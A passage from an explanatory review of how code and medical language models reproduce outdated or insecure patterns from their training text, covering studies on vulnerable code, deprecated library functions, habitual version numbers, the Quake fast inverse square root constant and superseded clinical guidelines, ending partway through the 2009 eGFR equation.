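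The software library a model uses can affect the security of its code more than the choice of model does. When a task required a program to read a YAML settings file, the Python prompt imported an unsafe reading function, and about 80% of the working programs were insecure. Programs that called the safe alternative were always secure. In JavaScript, where the usual function is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure. When programs had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working programs in Go had a flaw, compared with 4% in Python. The Python rate was lower because the library requires the programmer to name the permitted method.

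### Asking again usually gives the same flaw

*SPLASH* compares several programs written by the same model for the same task. Across 899 tasks and 12 models, 38,774 programs worked, but 14,495 of those (37%) were insecure. For 86% of the insecure programs, all the model's other samples for that task at the same temperature were also insecure.

For the open models, "every other sample" means at most two samples, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, but it is still far above chance. If insecure answers were spread randomly over the working programs, two other samples would both be insecure 14% of the time, and a single other sample would be insecure 37% of the time.

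The models also wrote insecure code with about as much confidence as secure code. *SPLASH* ranks programs by how uncertain the model was while writing them. Insecure programs ranked higher in uncertainty than secure ones only 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Jesse and colleagues had already found that Codex rated lines matching a known bug and lines matching the fix as about equally natural, as we would expect from a model that has learned both versions as ordinary code.

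Differences between tasks explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while differences between models explained 6%. Shared errors in the training text would produce this pattern, but so would a test for a requirement that isn't in the task description, since every model would lack the same information.

The six models in Wu and colleagues' test did not all fail on the same tasks. At least one model produced a secure working program for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model, Claude Fable 5. But four or more models succeeded on only 79 tasks, so a majority vote would have selected a secure program less often than Claude Fable 5 wrote one alone. To benefit from the models' differences, someone has to recognise the secure program even when most of the others are insecure.

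### How much does a security reminder help?

In Wu and colleagues' second run, a one-sentence reminder asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, and barely changed how many of those three models' programs worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points.

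*Broken by Default* reports a much smaller effect from more detailed instructions, which told five older models to follow good security practice and guard against numbers growing too large to store. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). It fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large and 8 for GPT-4o, and did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell by 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rose by 2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of one program out of 50 in each case.

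The two studies measure different things, but their results still disagree. For GPT-5.6-Sol, working but insecure programs fell from 64.4% to 41.4% of all tasks, a reduction of more than a third. In *Broken by Default*, the number of vulnerable programs fell by only 6%.

Differences between the models are one likely reason. Wu and colleagues tested 2026 agents at their highest reasoning settings, and these agents could read the project and test their code before finishing, while the older models wrote each program in one go. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also a 2026 agent and hardly benefited, so using a newer agent doesn't guarantee a large gain.

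The tasks and grading also differ. Wu and colleagues ran attacks against finished programs, whereas *Broken by Default* used an analysis tool that combines known patterns with the Z3 solver. The paper did not require the programs to work to be graded. The founders of the company that makes the tool wrote it.

Many of the flaws the tool reports concern memory. To reserve space for n numbers, a program multiplies n by the size of each one. If the result is too large for the format that stores it, the program may reserve too little space. The tool checks this multiplication using 32-bit numbers, but many current systems use 64 bits, where the same line may be harmless. If the tool counts the usual line as a flaw whatever system the program runs on, instructions would appear to have little effect on a model that writes that line.

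The paper attributes the omission to the training data, noting that most C code on the internet lacks the check. That is plausible, but the reminder experiment can't confirm it. With Wu and colleagues' reminder, three of the four models reached about 50% on memory safety, so at least the newer models can often write such checks when asked. Testing old and new models on the same tasks, with the same reminder and grading, would separate the possible causes.

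### Insecure code elsewhere in the project

An agent usually reads other files before it writes new code, and it may copy a flaw it finds there. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only the security of the existing code.

In one experiment, agents built 96 server applications. The share of new programs that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average when the folder already held unrelated, insecure applications than when it was empty. In the other experiment, agents filled gaps in five real C and C++ projects, and the researchers varied the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average when that code was less secure.

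The two results differ by a factor of ten, but they have different baselines. The 3.4% is measured against giving the model no examples, while the 35.4% is measured against giving it secure examples, so it includes any benefit from seeing good code. The real projects also contained code that did nearly the same thing as the missing part, whereas the server applications were independent of one another. The C and C++ experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, and it checked that the project compiled and withstood an attack, but not that the new code worked as intended.

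Sun and colleagues found that insecure examples had little effect when their flaws could not apply to the new task. The agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer, but still some, when told to be cautious. This suggests that the agents used related code as a model to follow, rather than becoming careless in general. Every agent tested copied flaws, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tested on the C and C++ tasks.

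A flaw copied this way is not necessarily an inherited error, because the agent may have picked it up from a file it had just opened and never seen it in training. Training did teach the agent to continue in the style of the surrounding code, which is usually what a programmer wants.

### Models can often find the flaws they write

Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The rate in *Broken by Default* was close to this, at 78.7%, and ranged from 12 of 18 programs for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the agents to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Models may be wrong about their own reasons, but this explanation is consistent with the results of the experiment that changed the existing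 code.

*Broken by Default* compares its 78.7% with an overall vulnerability rate of 55.8% and describes a gap between what models know and what they write. The two numbers come from different sets of prompts and partly different models.

*SPLASH* offers a stricter test than a review of flawed programs alone, because the model has to choose between secure and insecure ones. Open models chose from six samples of their own programs, judging each by the difference between a security review and a style review. They picked a secure program 67.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. A single 32-billion-parameter model that judged all the models' programs reached 74.3%.

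Models varied widely in their ability to review code. When judging its own work, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B picked a secure program 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so 76% of the time. Many models therefore have some security knowledge that they don't use when writing code, but the results are more modest than the review figures suggest. The smallest models lack that knowledge, and asking them to review their code again will not solve this.

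### Inherited flaws and unstated requirements

Inheritance is clearest when a model reproduces a long passage of original code with the flaw intact. Flaws that come from common habits are less certain to be inherited, but there are probably more of them. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a program had to pass a command to the operating system. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts of the command into a single piece of text, which let a user insert extra commands. The other four models kept the parts separate, which is just as easy and prevents the attack. In another task, three models read an uploaded settings file with the library's standard function, and two used the safe one.

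We can't tell from such a choice alone whether a model learned it from flawed code. But these are familiar ways to write a program, they work in ordinary use, and nothing in the task required the insecure version. A security reminder brought three of the four models to about 50% on tasks in which a program reads data that an outsider could have altered, such as uploaded settings. If a model avoids a flaw once someone mentions security, an insecure habit learned from the training text explains the flaw better than ignorance does.

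Other failures seem to come more from missing information. All six models failed a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. They had to write a small section of its settings, including a password. They labelled the password like the neighbouring settings, so the program printed it with the rest. In a task from LocalAI, a server for running AI models, all six let the server read any file a user named, although the corrected version allows only files in one folder. The task descriptions did not say which information was secret or which files were off limits.

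Across all six models, the code was both working and secure in 0.7% of attempts at tasks about exposing information, 2.4% at tasks about servers fetching things they should refuse to fetch, and 34.3% at tasks about memory safety. The first two categories still ranked near the bottom when the models were given the reminder, which was a general instruction to be careful and did not specify what the program's owner wanted to protect.

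An experienced programmer might still have noticed the word "password" and asked where it would appear. So these tests are fair, but failing them is only weak evidence that a model inherited the error from people, even though the flaw matches a known one. The original programmers may have made the same omission for the same reason: they were thinking about what the function should do, not about who might misuse it. Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents to pass functional tests contributes to the problem, and recommend training that also scores how well the code withstands attack.

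## Why do coding models use outdated functions and customary numbers?

Correct code can become wrong when the software it depends on changes. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. Programs once called the function torch.gels to solve least-squares problems. In August 2019 PyTorch's maintainers told programmers to use torch.lstsq instead, and in June 2021 they replaced that with torch.linalg.lstsq. The public code that models are trained on probably includes all three functions.

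A deprecation is a notice in which a function's maintainers ask people to stop using it. They usually name a replacement and often remove the function some releases later.

### Why old calls stay in public code

A deprecated function usually keeps working for a while. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases the old call still ran after the deprecation was announced, so a programmer who did nothing would have seen a warning at most. By August 2025, 753 of the 830 had lost their original definition, their working call or both. But the old code stays in public repositories after it stops running, and models are pretrained on it like any other code.

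Wang and colleagues cite a finding that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls. It comes from a 2013 study of ten Android apps, which McDonnell, Ray and Kim presented again in *An Empirical Study of API Stability and Adoption in the Android Ecosystem* (2023). The 22% is an average across the apps, which ranged from 0% to 45%. The study treated a call as outdated if it lagged behind the newest version of Android, whether or not the function was deprecated, and counted only updates made by the time of the study. Those updates took a median of 14 months.

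McDonnell and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignored apps that deliberately support several versions of Android. Such apps need the old function because older phones don't have the new one. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud, Che and Yang, 2026) examined 4,336 updates to Android apps and found that developers commonly add a version check, which calls the new function on recent phones and the old one on the rest. Even carefully updated code can therefore still give models examples of the old function. About 14% of the 1,000 deprecated items analysed in the study had no recommended replacement.

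Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements, and found 19,103 pieces of code that used the replacement and 9,022 that used the deprecated function. The deprecated functions were more common in only one of eight libraries, Transformers, by 100 to 63. This sample is not any model's training text, and the balance must have been different in earlier years. Still, a model that always used the more common name would usually have used the new one, so something other than frequency must explain why models write the old one.

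### Old surroundings bring back old functions

Wang and colleagues cut off each of these 28,125 pieces of code just before the function call and had seven models write the next line at temperature 0. Among the completions that used either the old or the new function, 24.9% to 37.4% used the old one, depending on the model (the paper rounds this to 25–38%). Most completions used neither. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, but only 13.2% of its completions contained either function, so it wrote the old one in about 5% of all cases.

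The models chose the deprecated function 70–90% of the time in code whose author had used it, but 9–18% of the time in code whose author had used the replacement. The overall rate therefore depends on the share of old code in the test. With equal amounts of old and new code, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%.

Variable names and other calls in a file show roughly when someone wrote it, and a model trained to predict the next line continues in the style of that period. Flawed context had a similar effect on Karvonen's chess network. Wang and colleagues found that the names in old and new code for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When PyTorch moved functions to a new address without changing how programs use them, the context contained fewer clues, and the models wrote the old address 50–70% of the time.

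Using the old function in old code is not always a mistake, because some of those projects may run a version of the library that lacks the replacement. The 9–18% rate is better evidence of inherited error, because it comes from code where the programmer had already switched and the model still wrote the old function.

As a simple repair, the researchers also replaced each deprecated name with the current one when it appeared, then let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of these completions for each of the six open models. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead edit the model itself, which is a kind of retraining.

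### Naming the version is not enough

A user can tell a model which version of a library to write for. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions, using 328 Python problems, each based on a change that broke older code. One problem asked for a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, using version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the option bw, which that version had deprecated in favour of bw_method and bw_adjust.

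The leading models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems, although most of the library versions dated from before the models' training ended. These low scores don't measure version confusion alone, because a solution can also fail through an ordinary programming mistake. The benchmark has no matching set of problems about functions that never changed, which would help separate the two causes.

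Giving GPT-4.1 documentation raised its success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%. Error messages often helped more. When GPT-4.1-mini saw the error from one test and tried again, its success rate on the other, hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Unlike a version number, an error message shows the model that its usual approach has failed in this environment.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks three Python libraries across 29 versions and compares how models perform on functions that stayed the same and on those that maintainers added, removed or changed. The models had to choose the right function and recall its parameters (the inputs it accepts). The table gives their average scores out of 100.

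| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Newer and stronger models make fewer of these errors, but all of them do worse on functions that changed. Adding the version number to the prompt brought no measurable improvement, but describing what the function should do, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10–20 points.

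The gap was small for old versions of the libraries and grew with newer ones, as we would expect if the training text contained years of code for the old versions and little for the new ones. But the changed functions include recently added ones, which are rarer in any text, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity rather than confusion between versions. The parameters give clearer evidence of confusion. When models had to list a function's parameters from memory, generally 6–14% of their answers were right for a different version.

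When models chose the wrong function, they almost never chose one that existed only in another version of the library. Most wrong choices were either other functions from the requested version or names that had never existed in the library. This result doesn't show that models avoid deprecated functions, because a deprecated function counts as present in this test if it still appears in the documentation.

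Cipollone and colleagues ran the main test without tools or reasoning. When they switched reasoning on for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate from one release to the next. A coding agent could look up the installed version, which should prevent many of the errors. The researchers object that an agent looks things up only when it detects that it might be wrong, and an old call that still runs shows no sign of a problem.

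### When the documentation contradicts what the model learned

A model given the current documentation has two conflicting sources, that documentation and its training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict with 270 changes to Python libraries, taken from versions released after December 2023. The 11 models tested had all finished training before then, and each had to write a short example using the new or changed function.

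With only a brief description of the change, the models at least tried to follow it in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. When they also had the full documentation, they tried in 92.87% of cases, and 66.36% of those attempts ran. The share of all examples with an attempt that ran therefore rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

Models had the most trouble with changes to existing functions. With full documentation, 58% of those attempts ran, compared with 77% when the model had to switch to a recommended replacement. A replacement has a new name, but a changed function keeps its old name and may differ by only one parameter, so the old usage still seems to fit. Adding documentation could even make results worse, as when CodeLlama-13B's success rate on changed functions fell from 41.90% to 14.29%.

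The researchers' count of failures only weakly supports their conclusion that outdated patterns persist even when a model has the new specification. Under the best set-up, which also asked models to reason and check their work, 195 of 2,970 examples ignored the change. Just 16.4% of those, or about 1% of all examples, used only the old function. Another 42.1% of those left out what the update required, which may sometimes have been the old habit too. Far more examples, 781, adopted the change but did not run, most often because they misused the function, so these models mainly had trouble using something unfamiliar correctly.

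When the models reasoned first and then reviewed their own code, the share of attempts that ran rose from 66% to about 74%. All these models are old by design, so newer ones may do considerably better with supplied documentation.

Asking a model directly to modernise old code also seems to work well. Mahmud and colleagues gave a model 156 tasks that each required updating a deprecated Android call. It got 139 right with a standard prompt and 147 when the prompt also described how developers usually make that kind of change.

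### Version numbers copied by habit

Python programs often list the exact version of each library they need, such as requests 2.31.0. A programmer can look up whether that version is safe, but many people copy the number from an older project. This makes version numbers a kind of customary constant, which researchers have measured.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and write a version number next to each library they used. The models often gave the same version. When they gave one for requests, a library for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although more than 50 versions exist. For djangorestframework, it was 3.14.0 in 73% of cases.

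The models also chose old versions, with each model's median choice dating from 9 to 31 months before its training data ended. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training data, which ran to January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023. The researchers suggest that a version that has been popular for years appears in far more files than a recent one. This fits the pattern of a shared error. At any moment, the recommendations in most of the available text are old, and models from different companies make the same choice, so a vote among them would select it again.

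Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one library version with a publicly known security flaw. Most of those flaws (72–91%) had become public before the model's training data ended.

These percentages overstate how much harm the models' habits cause. The researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. When a model gave no version for a library, they assigned it the latest release, and some of those releases had known flaws. This is probably why Django 6.0.1, a very recent release, tops the list of flawed versions attributed to all the models.

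A second part of the study allows a rough correction. When GPT-5.4 listed the required libraries separately, it gave a version only 6% of the time, so nearly all its libraries counted as the latest release, and 28.1% of its answers included a known flaw. When versions went next to the code instead, it gave one 95% of the time, and 46.2% of its answers included a known flaw. The difference of 18 percentage points is a better estimate of how much its habitual version numbers added, though the format may also have changed which libraries it chose.

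Old version numbers can also stop a program from running. Python 3.12 removed the distutils module, which some older library versions need during installation, so they failed to install on the test machines. Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Supplying version limits from an outside source substantially reduced both security flaws and failed installations.

### The fast inverse square root

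The best-known customary constant in programming is probably 0x5f3759df, a whole number written in base 16. It comes from the source code of *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 video game. Games constantly need 1/√x, for example to work out how light falls on a surface, and the usual calculation was slow on the processors of the time. The game's code estimates it in four steps:

1. Take the 32 bits that store x and read them as a whole number, I.
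2. Calculate 0x5f3759df − I/2.
3. Read the bits of the result as an ordinary decimal number again. This is the first guess, y₀.
4. Improve the guess once with y₁ = y₀(1.5 − 0.5xy₀²).

The second step works because of how computers store such numbers. A positive number x = 2^e(1 + m), with m between 0 and 1, has the bits

I = 2²³(e + 127 + m).

The logarithm of x to base 2 is e + log₂(1 + m), and log₂(1 + m) is close to m + σ for a small constant σ. The bits of x, read as a whole number, are therefore roughly its logarithm, stretched and shifted:

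I ≈ 2²³(log₂ x + 127 − σ).

Taking 1/√x multiplies the logarithm by −1/2. Applying this to the formula gives the bits of the answer:

I_y ≈ (3/2) · 2²³(127 − σ) − I/2.

The first term is the constant 0x5f3759df, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.045. This value of σ is a compromise, because the true difference between log₂(1 + m) and m varies from 0 to 0.086.

The fourth step is Newton's method, a standard way to improve an estimate. If the first guess has a relative error of ε, so that y₀ = (1 + ε)/√x, then

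y₁ = (1 − (3/2)ε² − (1/2)ε³)/√x.

The worst first guess is 3.44% too low and occurs near x = 3.73. Putting ε = −0.0344 into the formula gives an error of about 0.175%, which is the largest error after one step.

In 2003 the mathematician Chris Lomont found a better constant, 0x5f375a86, which lowers the largest error from 0.17523% to 0.17512%, an improvement of about one part in 1,700. The original constant is therefore almost the best possible if the code's other numbers stay fixed.

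But 1.5 and 0.5 are customary numbers too. They come from the textbook form of Newton's method, which suits a program that repeats the step until the answer is precise enough. The game takes only one step. The formula for y₁ shows that, apart from rounding, the result is then never too high, so all the errors lie between 0 and −0.175%. Changing 1.5 and 0.5 to make every result slightly larger centres the errors around zero and halves the largest one. In 2010 the programmer Jan Kadlec adjusted all the numbers together and reduced the largest error even more.

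| Constant | Improvement step | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df (original) | y(1.5 − 0.5xy²) | 0.1752% |
| 0x5f375a86 (Lomont) | y(1.5 − 0.5xy²) | 0.1751% |
| 0x5f3759df | y(1.50131 − 0.50044xy²) | 0.088% |
| 0x5f1ffff9 (Kadlec) | 0.703952253y(2.38924456 − xy²) | 0.065% |

Kadlec's version is 2.7 times as accurate as the original and needs the same number of multiplications, but it is better only for this exact use. A second round of Kadlec's step would make the result about 2% too low, whereas a second textbook step would reduce the error to about 0.0005%.

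A model trained only on copies of the game's code would be unlikely to produce the last two rows of the table. Finding them takes a calculation or a search that measures the error.

### What Copilot's copy showed

In July 2021, shortly after GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of it writing the *Quake* function. Copilot reproduced the original programmers' comments, including the swearing, and then added the wrong licence.

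The comments are much stronger evidence of memorisation than a matching number would be, since nobody would write the same jokes independently. But this was one demonstration, and a user who starts typing this famous function probably wants the famous version. It doesn't show what a model would write if asked for an accurate 1/√x. No study appears to have measured how often current models use the old constant when a better one would work.

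Copying the code today can cause worse problems than a slightly larger error. The original stores the bits of x in a variable of type long, which had 32 bits on the game's target machines but has 64 on most current Linux and Mac systems. On those systems, the code reads past the end of the number and can return a wrong answer. Most desktop processors also have a built-in instruction that estimates 1/√x with an error of at most 0.037%, and the trick is usually slower and less accurate than that instruction.

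### Seeds, learning rates and password hashes

There is little evidence about other customary constants. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models favoured a wrong number more often when the training text had contained it, but their counts were small and the numbers were known bugs. No study appears to have compared what models write with the best available value for the three defaults below, but we can still work out what harm a poor choice would do.

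**Random seeds.** Programs that use random numbers often set a seed, which makes the sequence of numbers the same on every run. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A model that copies 42 does no harm if the purpose is to make a run repeatable, because any other fixed number would do as well on average. In code that generates password-reset links, any fixed seed would be a serious mistake, because an attacker could predict the links.

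**Learning rates.** The learning rate sets how far a neural network's internal numbers move at each training step. For Adam, a widely used training method, the usual default is 0.001. This is often a reasonable start for a new network, but BERT's developers recommended 0.00002 to 0.00005 for fine-tuning that early language model. Fine-tuning BERT with the default would make the steps 20 to 50 times too large. A poor learning rate can waste a lot of computing time, but the problem tends to show up in the results, and a few short trial runs will usually find a better rate.

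Websites should store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, instead of the password. A common method, PBKDF2, repeats the scrambling many times so that an attacker who steals the hashes must spend more time on every guess. The PBKDF2 standard published in 2000 recommended at least 1,000 repetitions. Computers have since become much faster, and in 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, raised its recommendation for the common SHA-256 version to 600,000. If a website still uses 1,000, an attacker can test 600 times as many passwords in the same time.

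Of the three, this one is the most likely to do lasting damage unnoticed. Logging in works just as well with 1,000 repetitions, and slightly faster, so an ordinary test would pass. A programmer can easily find a better value by following current advice and timing the calculation on the server. If models choose repetition counts the way they choose library versions, they will often write a number that was popular several years ago, but this prediction still needs to be tested.

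Leaving the number out may be safer. Django, a Python framework for building websites, regularly raises its default count in new releases, so a program that doesn't set its own number gets the higher one when its owner updates Django. If a model writes an explicit number, the program stays at whatever value was common in the model's training text.

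## Do models repeat medical practice that has been abandoned?

Medicine replaces old advice, much as software libraries replace old functions. A trial can reverse a practice, as in 1989, when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs doctors gave to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack increased deaths. Medical societies also revise guidelines and withdraw formulas, and journals retract papers. As with code, the old text stays in circulation and often outnumbers the new. Outdated medical advice is harder to notice than outdated code, which may fail when someone runs it.

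### Questions whose answers changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on the conclusions of systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on one question. They used reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new evidence appears. They collected the abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini then turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

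The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions with verdicts. Of these, 12,122 come from reviews that Cochrane never updated. The other 4,379 come from successive versions of reviews on 1,535 topics, and the verdict changed for 512 of those topics. The researchers checked these 512 by hand and released them separately as MedChangeQA.

One of the 512 is about whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for larger and better trials, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 the verdict had changed to "supported", because the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria become more likely.

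Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory at temperature 0. The table shows how often each model gave the outdated verdict and how well its answers matched the old and new verdicts. The match is an F1 score out of 100, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases that belong to a verdict and rarely gives that verdict to other cases.

| Model | Outdated verdicts given | Match with old verdicts | Match with new verdicts |
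|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

These figures are weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. A model that guessed at random among three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time.

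The mix of verdicts also changed, with "not enough information" falling from 237 to 160 and "supported" rising from 152 to 221. A model that always answered "not enough information" would therefore score about 5 points higher on the old verdicts, and one that always answered "supported" would score about 5 points higher on the new ones. Only Llama 3.3's two scores differ by more than that, so a general tendency towards caution or agreement could explain the other seven results.

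The evidence is clearer in the full dataset, where the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Their training text ran into 2023, so the training cutoff can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

To look for a cause, the researchers used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text. They searched that text for every review's title and found that mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Older reviews have had more time to spread through other papers and websites.

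This confirms that the old text outnumbers the new, but not that this imbalance causes the errors. An updated Cochrane review usually keeps its title, so a title search can't always tell the versions apart. OLMo 2 also gave the fewest outdated verdicts of the eight models, although its training text is the only one in which older reviews are known to outnumber newer ones.

Current evidence helped somewhat. When the researchers gave the models the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best model still scored only 42.2.

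### Why models know current guidelines better than old ones

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict the idea that models favour old advice. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines, in which medical societies set out how to diagnose and treat a condition. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

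GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% of the time, and one of the two invented answers 2.9% of the time. It therefore picked the outdated answer about ten times as often as the average invented one. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the ratio was about 3.5. Errors that cluster on a previously correct answer are better evidence of inheritance than the MedChangeQA scores, although the outdated answer may also have looked more plausible than the invented ones.

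The researchers then gave the year of the older guideline and asked what it advised. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines, depending on the model. In a comparison that included search tools, GPT-5 without tools got 79.7% right for current guidelines and 37.7% for old ones.

But the model was also less accurate on current guidelines that a society had issued more recently. Accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden drop at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones.

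The two findings fit together if a model tends to give whichever version of the advice appears most often in its training text. Suppose one society changed its advice in 2008 and another in 2022, and the training text ends in 2024. That text includes 16 years of writing after the first change but only two years after the second. The model will probably give the new advice on the first topic and the old advice on the second. If a user asks what the first society recommended in 2005, the model may still give the 2008 advice. Such a model would do well on most current guidelines and badly on historical ones, but would be out of date where a change is recent.

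Neither study tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require counting how often each version of the advice appears in a model's training text and comparing those counts with the model's answers.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose historical knowledge during training. Alternatively, a model may retain both the old and the new advice but not when each applied. The researchers asked models about both versions for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right year in only 3.6% of cases. In 12.7% it accepted only the newest advice whatever the year, and in 78.2% its answers followed no consistent pattern. The test is demanding because each case required 54 mutually consistent answers.

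A model that can't answer questions about a 2005 guideline may fail a doctor trying to understand a decision in an old medical record, though this doesn't harm a patient asking about treatment today. Search tools helped GPT-5 more with such historical questions, raising its score by 6 to 14 percentage points, than with current ones, where one tool raised its score by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.2.

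### Given the new guideline, do models apply it?

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from the collection of guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench. In the main test of this dataset, ChronoEvo, a model receives the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline and must produce the updated recommendation, so it doesn't need to remember anything or find the right document.

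GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the revision required. The table gives results for six of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied | Gap between recognised and applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 points |
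| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 points |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, did not fully apply the revision in more than a fifth of cases. MedGemma also failed to apply some revisions fully, despite its additional medical training. Qwen3-4B had the most trouble when one recommendation replaced another. It recognised 94.5% of these changes but fully applied only 41.1%. However, there were only 73 such cases, and the differences among the 12 kinds of revision were not statistically significant overall.

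Most of this gap is probably not inherited error. Qwen3-4B did not fully apply 41.5% of the revisions, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it left out a detail or a condition on who should receive the treatment, or gave the recommendation the wrong strength. Longer recommendations were also harder to apply in full, as we would expect if the main problem is omission. When outdated advice did remain, the model may have copied it from the prompt, which contained the old recommendation.

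Outdated content was more common when a guideline adjusted existing advice than when it added something new. It appeared in 10.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers about changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% of its answers about additions. An adjusted recommendation resembles the old one, just as the changed functions that coding models had trouble with in Ashik and colleagues' test resembled their earlier versions.

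Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over conflicting older guidance. The share of answers containing outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of revisions applied in full rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. Such an instruction can reduce the use of old advice, but it doesn't identify the details the model has missed.

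Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged that 144 had not fully applied the revision, but that only 61 of those were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately over-represented certain kinds of cases, so these proportions don't apply to the whole dataset. The clinicians' review does support GPT-5's automated judgements, which might otherwise be in doubt because GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge instead, the gap for Qwen3-4B was 31.4 points, close to the 32.3 points under GPT-5.

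### The race coefficient in kidney estimates

A withdrawn formula makes it possible to measure an inherited error as a number. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The estimate is called eGFR. A widely used equation, published in 2009, is

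eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black].

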